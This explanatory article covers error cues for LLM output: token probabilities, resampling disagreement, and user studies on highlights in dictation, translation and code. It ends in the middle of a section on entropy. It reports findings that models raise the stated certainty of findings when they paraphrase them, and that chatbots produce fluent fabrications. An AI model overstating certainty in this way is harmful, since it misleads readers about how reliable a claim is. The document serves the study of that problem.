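# Showing users token probabilities and disagreement between resampled answers to help them spot AI errors

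## Why fluent answers hide errors, and the two signals that could reveal them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Their answers contain errors, and the errors usually read just like the rest. Researchers and designers have therefore tried to add an *error cue*, which is anything in an answer or its display that warns a reader it may be wrong. Some cues colour or underline words to which the model gave a low probability. Others show where the model's answers disagree when it is asked the same question several times. Both kinds rely on the model alone and don't check its answers against an outside source. Only experiments with people can show whether these cues help them catch errors.

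### What a hesitant speaker gives away

People give signs of error without meaning to. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, showed 56 people a film of a staged assault, then interviewed them straight afterwards and again two weeks later. Wrong statements contained more pauses of over two seconds and more hedges such as "I think" or "maybe". After allowing for the other cues and the witness's own confidence, each extra hedge went with 29% lower odds that a statement was right. Sounds like "uh", however, were slightly more common in correct statements.

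Pauses and hedges also became rarer by the second interview. Half the witnesses wrote down their memories four times between the interviews, and their confidence in wrong statements rose by 6.5 points on a 100-point scale, while their confidence in correct ones barely changed.

Listeners pick up only some of this. In *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues (2025) played statements from the first interviews to 277 people in Sweden, the United States and India, most of whom knew no Swedish. Half the statements were wrong. The listeners judged 65% of the correct statements to be correct, but also 59% of the incorrect ones. They did better than chance, but their stronger tendency was to believe the witness.

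A story that changes is another warning, but a contradiction is a stronger warning than an added detail. Police officers, lawyers and mock jurors all treat inconsistency as a sign of a bad witness, according to Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*. If a witness first describes a thief as brown-haired and later as blond, at least one version is wrong. But Krix and colleagues found that details mentioned only in the second interview were nearly as accurate as repeated ones, although experienced detectives guessed that they would be as unreliable as contradictions. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* cites figures from the psychologists Gilbert and Fisher in which 95% of repeated details were accurate, compared with 87% of late additions and 49% of contradictory details. Anyone comparing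 several AI answers faces the same distinction between a fact that changes and a fact that one answer leaves out.

### Why one AI answer lacks these cues

A chatbot can state a doubtful date as fluently as a well-established one. It can add "probably" or "I think", but those words are generated like the rest of the text and may not appear where errors are likely. A user who asks only once also has no second answer to compare.

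*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people and models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, their estimates favoured the right one about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' own probabilities did so 75 to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about errors that the explanations mostly failed to convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The exact figures may not carry over to current systems, because the study used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) and the researchers chose a set of questions that included many hard ones.

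Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a smaller, more qualitative study, *Plausibility as Failure*, in which three evaluators and two analysts went through answers from four chatbots. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers. In one case, Gemini described the outcomes of a Brussels summit that never took place and cited respectable references on related topics. A crowd study in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) also found that when a model objected to something false, most forms of objection failed to convey that the statement was inaccurate.

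Models can also remove the hedges a human author used to signal uncertainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or simplify scientific findings and radiology reports, or to recast the findings as news. The expressed certainty changed in up to 75% of the rewrites, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased its own medical paraphrases, the share with inflated certainty rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them. Readers therefore can't rely on a model's rewrite to show where the source was uncertain. The study tested only rewriting, so it doesn't show how often models overstate certainty in their own answers.

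### How a model produces text

A model writes in *tokens*, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose there are only three candidates, with scores of 4, 3 and 1. Raising e to each score gives about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (rounding pushes their sum slightly above 1). The software then draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step.

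A setting called *temperature* controls how evenly probability is spread across the candidates. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities above unchanged, while 0.5 raises the leading candidate's probability to 0.88 and 2 lowers it to 0.55. At 0 the software always takes the leading candidate, yet the models that Belem and colleagues tested distorted certainty more often at this setting, mostly by overstating it.

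The *token probability* is the probability the model gave to a token, given the text before it. Software usually reports its natural logarithm, the *log probability*, which is 0 for a token with probability 1 and about −1.35 for a token with probability 0.26. Access to these values varies by provider. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) reports that in April 2025 they were available for at most the five most likely candidates per step from ChatGPT and for none from Gemini. *Resampling* means asking the same model the same question several times with random choice switched on, and then looking for *sampling disagreement*, which is differences in content between the answers. It doesn't require access to token probabilities.

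### One choice of word, or the same content again

When the whole answer is a single token, token probabilities and disagreement between resampled answers provide nearly the same information. Thelwall and Yang had ChatGPT grade journal articles from one to four stars, and the probabilities of the alternative grades predicted reasonably well how often each grade appeared when the grading was repeated. In longer prose the two signals diverge, because a token probability describes one word choice at one point in one text.

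A model writing a biography has reached "She was a professional". For the next word, it gives "footballer" a probability of 0.45, "football" (the start of "football player") 0.40, "Dutch" 0.10 and "swimmer" 0.05. A display that marks every word with a probability below 0.5 would flag "footballer", even though "footballer" and "football player" state the same fact and have a combined probability of 0.85. Resampling would give "footballer" in some answers and "football player" in others, and a reader would see no disagreement.

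*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons a word can have low probability: several claims could come next, several wordings fit the same claim, or several conflicting facts could fill the same place. Only the third bears on whether the text is true. To isolate it, the paper's *claim-conditioned probability* uses a second language model to compare each alternative word with the one actually written. The score is the total probability of words that keep the meaning, divided by the total for words that either keep or contradict it. "Dutch" is excluded because it makes a different kind of claim, so "footballer" scores 0.85 / 0.90, or about 0.94.

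If the text is instead "She was born in", the model might give a probability of 0.45 to "1974", 0.40 to "1975", 0.05 to "1973" and 0.10 to "Rotterdam". Suppose it writes "1974", which has the same token probability as "footballer" had. The other years contradict "1974", so its score is 0.45 divided by the years' total of 0.90, or 0.5. In the paper's example, a generated biography of Madonna, plain probability flagged a correct claim, while the new score flagged an incorrect number of Grammy awards.

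In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the step-by-step reasoning that nine fairly small models wrote while solving mathematics, science and common-sense problems. The most frequent low-probability tokens fell into two groups. Some were nearly interchangeable openers and fillers such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which would be noise to someone reading a display that marks single words. Others expressed doubt outright, such as "confuse", "misunderstood" and "messed".

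Low probabilities were more informative when averaged over a whole piece of reasoning. Pathak and colleagues tried different cut-offs and found that the least probable 10% of tokens best separated right from wrong solutions. However, their measures of separation ignore which group had the higher confidence. For one model on one set of arithmetic problems, the wrong solutions had the higher average confidence, so a cue built on that signal would have misled readers.

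Another weakness of token probabilities is that each one is calculated given the earlier text, so a mistake that follows from an earlier mistake can still get a high probability. If an answer gives the wrong birth year for a woman, the year it later gives for her twentieth birthday can be wrong by the same number of years and still get a high probability, because it fits the birth year already stated. Resampling starts again from the question, so the birth year can vary between answers.

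Measuring disagreement between resampled answers has its own drawbacks. The model must write many answers, and Fadeeva and colleagues object that long answers may diverge so far that matching up individual claims becomes hard. Something must also judge which answers mean the same. This judgment is part of computing *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely the answers spread over different meanings. If a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, there is little disagreement to reveal the error.

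Both signals also leave open the *granularity* of a warning, meaning whether it should cover a word, a claim, a reasoning step or the whole answer. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a single token as too small to carry a meaning and the full output as often too large for judging correctness.

### Measuring whether a cue helps

Researchers can use two measures to evaluate the signal before users see it. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. About 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. *AUROC* is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The percentages above from Steyvers and colleagues are AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers and 0.75 to 0.78 for the models.

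Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good AUROC, or vice versa. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. A model that gives every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong one 98% has a perfect AUROC, but few readers would act on a difference of one percentage point.

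How people use a cue has to be measured separately. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong AI answer. *Discrimination* is how much more often users accept right answers than wrong ones. Among the listeners who judged eyewitnesses, discrimination was 6 percentage points (65% minus 59%). The invented figures below show why a fall in overreliance is not enough.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
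|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Cue A | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Cue B | 88% | 45% | 43 points |

Cue A cuts overreliance by 20 points, but users also reject right answers 20 points more often. They have become more suspicious in general and are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the cue's designer might report the drop in overreliance as a success. Cue A may still be worth using where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, but a blanket warning above every answer might have the same effect without any signal from the model. Only cue B helps users judge *which* answers to doubt.

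Studies often report outcomes that are easier to collect. Trust ratings can change without any change in users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as the longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments showed. Agreement with the AI includes accepting both right and wrong answers. If half the answers are right, 80% agreement could mean that users accepted every right answer and 60% of the wrong ones, or 80% of both. Time is also ambiguous, because a user who takes longer may be checking a doubtful claim or trying to work out what the colours mean.

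Helping people tell right AI answers from wrong ones does not always make their final answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues' participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the AI had been right in 39% of them. The researchers then simulated a better display by keeping only the responses in which the wording of the explanation ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") happened to match the model's probability. In that subset, participants' estimates separated right from wrong answers better than before, but the answers they chose were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one.

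## Marking doubtful words for transcribers and translators

Researchers tried marking doubtful words in dictation software long before chatbots. Dictation errors are hard to spot for much the same reason as a chatbot's. The software writes only real words, so "affect" in place of "effect" doesn't stand out. Experimenters also know what the speaker said, so they can check the transcript against it.

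### Underlined and unmarked errors in dictation

Vertanen and Kristensson, in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008), had 16 people dictate short news passages, 20 with doubtful words underlined and 20 without. For each stretch of sound, the software gave probabilities to several candidates, such as 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "fat" and 0.1 for "bat", and displayed the most probable one. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, extra and missing words, was 8.5%. With underlining on, the software underlined doubtful words in red, more strongly the lower their probability, and showed a red gap where a word might be missing. Participants clicked on each error they noticed and the software corrected it at once, so the experiment measured how well they found errors rather than how fast they typed.

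Overall, underlining made little difference. With it, participants took 9.7 seconds per passage and found 84% of errors, compared with 9.0 seconds and 81% without it. Chance could explain both differences. Vertanen and Kristensson then divided the errors at a probability of 0.9, above which the line was almost too pale to see. Errors above that point were in effect *unmarked errors*, which the display gives no warning about.

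| Errors | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81% | 84% |
| Probability 0.9 or lower (visibly underlined) | 81% | 92% |
| Probability above 0.9 (unmarked) | 82% | 71% |

Without underlining, participants found the errors that would have been underlined and those that would not equally often. With underlining, they found 11 percentage points more of the underlined errors and 11 points fewer of the unmarked ones. The gain is well established (p = 0.001). The loss is less certain, since a difference at least that large would occur in about 8.5% of such experiments even if underlining had no effect on unmarked errors. Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that participants trusted the display and stopped checking words that weren't underlined. Participants did not trust it blindly, though, since they clicked on correct words slightly less often with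 underlining than without.

The averages in the table imply that about 60% of the errors had a visible underline. A gain of 11 points on those errors and a loss of 11 points on the other 40% nearly cancel out. If gains and losses are always about equal, underlining helps people find more errors only when it marks more than half of the errors.

Confidence scores from newer speech recognisers miss many errors and flag many correct words. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine recognisers on 90 English recordings. Depending on the recogniser, the scores flagged between 36% and 64% of the errors, and between 41% and 55% of the flagged words were wrong. These figures are generous because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each transcript by checking it against the correct text,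 which a real product couldn't do. They also left out missing words, which have no confidence score.

These scores look better when measured by AUROC, which ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, because AUROC compares one wrong word with one right word, while a transcript contains many more right words than wrong ones. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper had an AUROC of 0.83. In a 100-word passage with eight errors, its flagging rates would lead to about nine underlined words, of which four would be errors and five would be correct. The other four errors would not be underlined.

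Kuhn and colleagues had 36 German speakers correct Whisper transcripts while the recording played once. The participants removed 47% of the errors without underlining, 48% with about 4% of words underlined, and 45% with 13 to 21% underlined. The sparse underlining did steer people, since underlined errors had 2.64 times the odds of being changed. The dense underlining had no reliable link to changes.

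### How accurate must the marks be?

Professional translators often do a similar job, called *post-editing*, in which they correct a machine's draft. In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) tried to find out how accurate the marks must be before they help. Their 17 participants, all but one of them professionals, corrected 32 sentences translated from English into German. Every word was coloured either on a scale from green (probably right) to red (probably wrong) or in just those two colours.

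Some of the colours came from a real error detector with an F1 score of 63.5%. An F1 score is high only when most red words are wrong and most wrong words are red. To imitate detectors with F1 scores of 75%, 85% and 95%, the researchers started from the correct labels and flipped some of them, most often on nouns, where the real detector made most mistakes.

The real detector scored 1.5 on a nine-point scale of helpfulness, and the simulated ones scored 3.25, 7 and 8. Participants also worked faster with the two best detectors. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that marks start to help when a detector's F1 reaches about 80%, well above what detectors could achieve at the time.

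The evidence for that threshold is weaker than it looks. No participant worked without colours, so the experiment ranks the detectors against one another but can't show that even the best one is better than plain text. With better detectors, the final translations did come closer to a reference translation, but the correct labels came from that same reference. An accurate detector would therefore steer people towards the reference's wording whether or not another wording was just as good, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

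Participants also preferred graded colours to plain red and green when the detector was good. But the exact shade was random in the simulated detectors, so a word labelled correct could be any shade of green. People can therefore like a display of uncertainty even when its finer gradations contain no information.

### Four versions of the same translation

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) added the missing comparison with plain text. They hired 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts that NLLB, an openly available translation model, had translated first.

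In each language, three translators helped to create one set of highlights, 12 did the main editing and six judged the results. The 12 editors worked on the same texts under four conditions:

- *No highlights*: the translators saw plain text.
- *Uncertainty highlights*: the marks came from the translation model's own token probabilities.
- *Detector highlights*: the marks came from XCOMET, a separate model trained on errors that people had labelled.
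- *Consensus highlights*: the marks showed words that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed.

That left three translators per condition in each language. The researchers put one fast, one average and one slow editor in every group, but one unusually careful or careless person could still shift a group's results.

The uncertainty highlights were based on *Monte Carlo dropout*, which measures how much a word's probability changes when parts of the network are missing, rather than on low probability alone. The software switches off a random selection of the model's internal units and records the log probability of every token in the translation. It does this ten times, with a new random selection each time, then calculates the variance of each token's ten values (their average squared distance from the mean). The researchers highlighted words with high variance, and set the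 cut-off so that these highlights would cover about as many words as those from XCOMET.

Suppose one word has a probability of 0.3 on all ten passes. Its log probability is always −1.20, so its variance is 0. Another word has a probability of 0.9 on five passes and 0.1 on the other five. Its log probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30, which also average −1.20, but their variance is 1.21. Averaging the log probabilities would treat the two words alike, while the variance method marks only the second. This may help with equivalent wordings such as "footballer" and "football player", because a word that shares its probability with a good synonym can have a low but steady probability.

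Sarti and colleagues compared the methods by *average precision*, which is higher when the words a method ranks as most doubtful are those that the earlier translators changed. Plain log probabilities scored 0.10 for Italian and 0.09 for Dutch. Variance scored 0.23 and 0.31, beating XCOMET, which scored 0.16 and 0.19 despite being trained on labelled errors. But the variance method requires access to the model's internal units, so an outside developer couldn't apply it to a commercial chatbot that provides only token probabilities.

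### Finding errors or prompting edits

None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, and differences between individuals mattered more. Among translators who worked both with and without highlights, two-thirds were slower with them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is marked, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post. The texts with and without highlights were different, though, which may explain part of the change in speed.

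Highlights had a clearer effect on how much text translators changed. In Italian, translators without highlights edited 5% of characters, and those with highlights edited 12 to 16%. In Dutch, the figures were 14% without highlights and 9 to 11% with them.

Translators changed highlighted text two to five times as often as the rest, but this alone doesn't show that the highlights were on errors, because the highlighting itself may have prompted some changes. The researchers therefore *projected* each set of highlights onto the work of the translators who had seen none, checking how often they had changed the places that would have been highlighted. If their edits cluster in those places, the highlights mark text that translators would want to change anyway.

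| Language and highlights | Marked text edited, highlights shown | Unmarked text edited, highlights shown | Marked text edited, highlights projected | Unmarked text edited, highlights projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, detector | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Italian, consensus | 37% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 8% | 22% | 12% |
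| Dutch, detector | 24% | 7% | 28% | 12% |
| Dutch, consensus | 26% | 6% | 28% | 11% |

In Italian, translators who saw no highlights changed 11% of the text the uncertainty method would have marked and 4% of the rest. That is a ratio of 2.75, compared with 1.2 for highlights placed at random, so the method located text that needed attention. Translators who saw the highlights changed 25% of the marked text, more than twice as much. They also changed nearly three times as much of the unmarked text, which suggests that the highlights made them more willing to edit in general, or that these three people would have edited more anyway.

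The Dutch translators, by contrast, changed marked text about as often whether or not they could see the highlights, but they changed unmarked text less often when they could (6 to 8% instead of 11 to 12%). This resembles the dictation experiment, where people found fewer of the errors that were not underlined. But not every edit corrects an error, so some of the missing edits may have been unnecessary.

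Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the difference between the languages, but chance is hard to rule out. With highlights, the overall editing rates were similar (12 to 16% in Italian, 9 to 11% in Dutch). The rates without highlights differed more, at 5% and 14%, but each of those groups had only three people.

Projection also can't show whether the prompted edits were good. A translator who changes a marked word that others left alone may have caught an error they missed or replaced one good word with another.

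### What the translators missed

Six judges in each language, who had not taken part in the earlier work, then rated the edited texts. Their overall quality scores differed little between conditions, partly because editing had already brought most passages close to the maximum. The conditions differed more in the number of major errors in a sample of 148 passages, and in how often editors corrected 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted in the translations. These included a deleted negation, swapped numbers and wrong acronyms.

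| Condition | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch | Planted errors marked | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 19 | 24 | none | 44% |
| Uncertainty | 42 | 18 | 100% | 60% |
| Detector | 28 | 30 | 62% | 60% |
| Consensus | 6 | 32 | 65% | 63% |

The counts of major errors, averaged over the three translators in each group, do not suggest that automatic highlights improve the finished text. With uncertainty highlights, more than twice as many major errors remained in Italian as with no highlights, but fewer remained in Dutch. Across both languages, 60 major errors remained with uncertainty highlights, 58 with detector highlights and 43 with no highlights. These counts are noisy. Italian translations edited with uncertainty highlights had 24 major mistranslations, compared with 21 in the unedited machine translation, so either the editors introduced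 errors or the judges were not entirely consistent.

The planted errors provide the best evidence for highlights. Sarti and colleagues report that translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these errors. Those figures are percentage points, and the relative increase was over a third. Each condition had six translators across the two languages, who together had 78 chances to correct a planted error.

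The uncertainty method marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, but this probably overstates how well it detects a model's own mistakes. The researchers inserted the errors by hand before computing the highlights, so the model was scoring words it had not generated. A word the model would never have generated is likely to stand out more than one of its own mistakes. The method's average precision was only 0.23 to 0.31 when measured against the earlier translators' changes to ordinary text.

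Translators left 40% of the planted errors uncorrected even with perfect marking. When the researchers deleted the negation from "No significant differences were found", the uncertainty highlights marked the place in both languages, but only two of the six translators who saw them restored the negation, compared with three of the six who worked without highlights.

XCOMET marked six of the planted errors in both languages and missed three in both, which allows a rough check on how its highlights affect the correction of unmarked errors. For the six marked errors, the average correction rate was 61% without highlights and 78% with them. For the three missed errors, it was 39% without highlights and 36% with them. As in dictation, highlights helped with marked errors but not with unmarked ones. Correction of unmarked errors did not fall much, but three errors and six translators per condition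 are too few to rule out a large loss.

### Why marks made by people helped so little

Consensus highlights, which show what professionals actually changed, worked much better than automatic ones in Italian, where only 6 major errors remained. In Dutch, 32 remained, more than with plain text, and the highlights didn't make translators consistently faster in either language.

One reason is that translators disagree about what needs changing. When Sarti and colleagues compared each of the three earlier translators' edits with the consensus of all three, average precision was only 0.53 for Italian and 0.55 for Dutch, even though each translator had contributed to that consensus. The translators who later worked with consensus highlights made about half of their edits outside the marked text. In translation, then, even an accurate record of several experts' edits is a poor guide to what the next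 expert will change. Predicting edits can still be useful in other work, since highlighting code that programmers were likely to change did speed them up.

A professional translator has to read every sentence, so highlights save reading only if the translator trusts the unmarked text enough to skim it. Some participants reported that they had found errors in unmarked text, so they ignored the highlights and checked each sentence. Others complained about false alarms, and one called the highlights "more of an eye distraction" because the marked words were often correct.

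In the questionnaires, most translators said the highlights had not influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results for the planted errors suggest that some were mistaken. But each translator saw only 13 planted errors in more than 300 passages, so even a real improvement would have been hard to notice, while they had to look at unnecessary highlights throughout. Only one of the six translators with consensus highlights said the highlights made editing faster and easier.

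A highlight also shows where a problem may be, but not what it is. The translator still has to decide whether the marked word is wrong, awkward or fine, and find a replacement if it needs one. Sarti and colleagues propose testing highlights together with suggested corrections, which would show the translator why a word is marked.

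## Marking doubtful tokens in AI-written code

A programmer who uses an AI assistant also corrects a machine's draft, deciding what to keep of each line or function the assistant proposes. The resulting code is easier to score than a translation because researchers can run *unit tests* on it, short checks that it gives the right output for particular inputs.

OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out its models, could already colour tokens by their probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) was apparently the first study to test whether such colours help programmers. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a lucky result afterwards.

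The researchers doubted that token probability was the right signal, since a new variable's name can have a low probability because many other names would work equally well. Programmers want to know which tokens they will have to change. The researchers therefore built a second signal, an *edit model*, which predicts how likely a programmer is to change or delete each token.

### Building the edit model

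The exercises came from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of 2022, wrote one answer to each, and the researchers kept answers that were reasonable but contained errors. Nine programmers then corrected the answers, with six working on each exercise. A token counted as edited if the programmer changed any of its characters, deleted it or turned it into a comment, which Python ignores. The predicted probability of an edit was the share of the six who had edited that token, so this edit model is closer to a table of past edits than to a model that could judge new code.

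The main experiment used three of these exercises, and everyone saw the same three Codex answers. One display marked the tokens that at least four of the six earlier programmers had edited, which came to 203 characters. To mark about as much text in the other display, the researchers had it mark every token with a probability below 0.694, which came to 205 characters. That cut-off was high enough that the display could mark a token even if its probability was greater than that of all the alternatives combined.

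This equalized the total amount of marking, but not the amount in each exercise. Most of the edit model's marks fell in *Ugly Number*, where Codex had used syntax that doesn't exist in Python. In the other two exercises, the edit model marked only one or two places, so its display there was cleaner as well as more accurate.

### One stray zero

The exercise *Base 7* is to write a function that converts an integer to base 7. Ten, for example, becomes "13", for one seven and three ones. Codex's answer put an extra "0" in every output. The edit model marked only that "0", and deleting it was enough to pass all the unit tests. The probability display marked keywords such as "class", "if", "else" and "return", which were all correct.

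Highlighting based on token probability tended to mark the places where a step in the program begins or ends. Several next steps can be reasonable at these points. After finishing one line, a programmer might test for negative numbers, start a loop or return a result. As with "footballer" and "football player", a token may have a low probability because there are other valid choices, even if the code is correct.

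In the third exercise, *Most Common Word*, marking tokens by probability caught one of the two errors but also flagged a harmless comment and a correct line. The edit model marked only the two errors. In *Ugly Number*, marking by probability missed the wrong function name and the lower-case "true" and "false", which must be capitalized in Python.

### Faster with one kind of mark

The 30 participants all worked for one large American technology company, and 16 had never used an AI completion tool. Each did the three exercises with three different displays, in random order. They had ten minutes per exercise and could run the unit tests at any time.

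| Average result | No highlights | Low probability marked | Likely edits marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per exercise | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Participants were clearly faster with the edit model's marks than with probability marks (p = 0.003), but the advantage over plain code is less certain (p = 0.066). The time limit probably made the difference look smaller, since 70% of participants ran out of time with plain code or probability marks, compared with 44% with the edit model. Chance could explain the differences in tests passed (p = 0.145), although the three displays ranked in the same order on every exercise.

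Probability marks brought no detectable benefit over plain code on any measure. Participants rated them slightly unhelpful and the edit model's marks neutral.

As with the translators' highlights, programmers may have edited marked tokens because of the marks or because they needed editing anyway. Programmers changed 46.5% of the tokens that the edit model would have marked when they saw no highlights, and 64.7% when they did. For tokens marked based on probability, the figures were 23.2% without highlights and 26.1% with them. So marks did prompt edits, but hardly any when they fell on code that looked fine.

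The edit model's marks don't seem to have discouraged edits elsewhere. Participants who saw them left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare this with 79.3% for plain code, but that figure includes the tokens that the edit model would have marked. Without them, the figure for plain code is also about 87%, by a rough calculation from the published averages. Most unmarked tokens were correct, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people overlooked unmarked errors.

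*Base 7* contained one such error. Even without the stray "0", the function failed on an unusual input that the unit tests didn't cover. Three of the nine participants with the edit model's marks submitted code with this error, as did three of ten with probability marks and two of eleven with plain code. Those numbers are too small to show a difference. But the three with the edit model's marks submitted after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 minutes for the three with probability marks and 7.53 minutes for the two with plain code.

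Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overreliance, in which a programmer deletes the highlighted "0", sees the tests pass and stops looking for errors. The passing tests alone could have led programmers to stop, and good highlights are supposed to save time. Still, several participants said they assumed that code without highlights was correct. No highlight on existing text could have shown this error, because the code for handling the unusual input was missing. The researchers suggest adding a mark in the margin where something may have been left out.

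### A best case for highlighting

Vasconcelos and colleagues fitted the edit model to the same Codex answers that the 30 participants later corrected. Its results therefore show what highlights can do when nearly all of them are in the right place, but not that any product could place them so well in new code. The researchers acknowledge this. They wanted to know whether good highlights would help at all before anyone built a larger model. The probability display used a method already available to developers, so the study was a fair test of that method. The method failed, though the test covered only one old model, three short programs and one cut-off.

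Two features of the set-up also favoured the edit model. First, all three answers were wrong and participants knew this from the unit tests, so the study can't show whether highlights help programmers decide which code to accept. Second, many of the marked errors were syntax errors, which an ordinary code editor would underline without any AI. One participant found the marks useful partly because the editor in the experiment gave so little feedback of its own.

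Vasconcelos and colleagues propose learning from usage logs to cover new code. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, already tracks how users edit its suggestions, and those records could train a general edit model. The researchers point out two problems. People also edit code for style, so some marks would fall on working code. The more serious problem is that people don't edit errors they don't notice, so the model would learn to leave those errors unmarked.

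Programmers overlook many errors. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about what a piece of code should do. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

### What the programmers asked for

After the exercises, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants pictures of other designs. Most disliked a single score for the whole answer, because it wouldn't help them find the error. Marking individual tokens was more useful, but the marks could easily become, as one participant put it, "a sea of color". Some suggested marking lines or blocks of code that do one job. Several liked darker and lighter shades, which would show them where to look first in a long program, but almost nobody wanted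 exact percentages.

Participants complained most that they weren't told why a token was marked. One couldn't tell whether to delete the marked token, add something to it or rewrite the whole line. This may be why participants gave even well-placed marks only a neutral rating. They saw little use in a list of alternatives for a single token, since they could type the correction faster, but they thought alternatives for whole lines or blocks might help. They also wanted to control how many marks appeared. Because participants were reacting to pictures, their answers show what programmers expect to like but don't show what would help them catch errors.

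### Finding doubtful lines in new code

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, came closer to an edit model that works on new code, without relying on errors that people happen to notice. They had GPT-4o answer programming problems and ran the answers against tests. When an answer failed, two other models tried to repair it while changing as little as possible. They counted the lines changed in the smallest successful repair as wrong. When no repair worked, they compared the answer with a known solution instead.

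They then tried several ways of predicting the wrong lines:

- *Token probability*: each line got the lowest probability of any token in it.
- *Resampling*: GPT-4o wrote five more answers. A token that survived in three of the five got a confidence of 0.6, and each line got the average for its tokens.
- *Stated confidence*: GPT-4o reread its answer and gave each line a number between 0 and 1.
- *Probes*: the researchers fed the code to a smaller model and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers that this model computes internally as it reads.

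| Signal | AUROC, all problems | AUROC, problems from real GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Resampling | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Probes | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.63 to 0.66 |

Token probability was a weak signal throughout, consistent with the failure of the probability marks in the user experiment. Probes did best overall, but only when they had trained on similar problems. Their AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.67 on sets of problems left out of training, as the right-hand column shows for real projects. Resampling did best on those projects, although it compares the code's wording rather than its behaviour and so counts harmlessly renaming a variable as disagreement. Gros and Devanbu didn't test any of these signals on programmers.

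### Scoring a whole program

Other recent methods give one score to a whole program. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combines three signals that suit code. The one that takes the least compute uses *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the candidates for a token. Entropy is the sum of each candidate's probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and 1.39 when four candidates share it equally.

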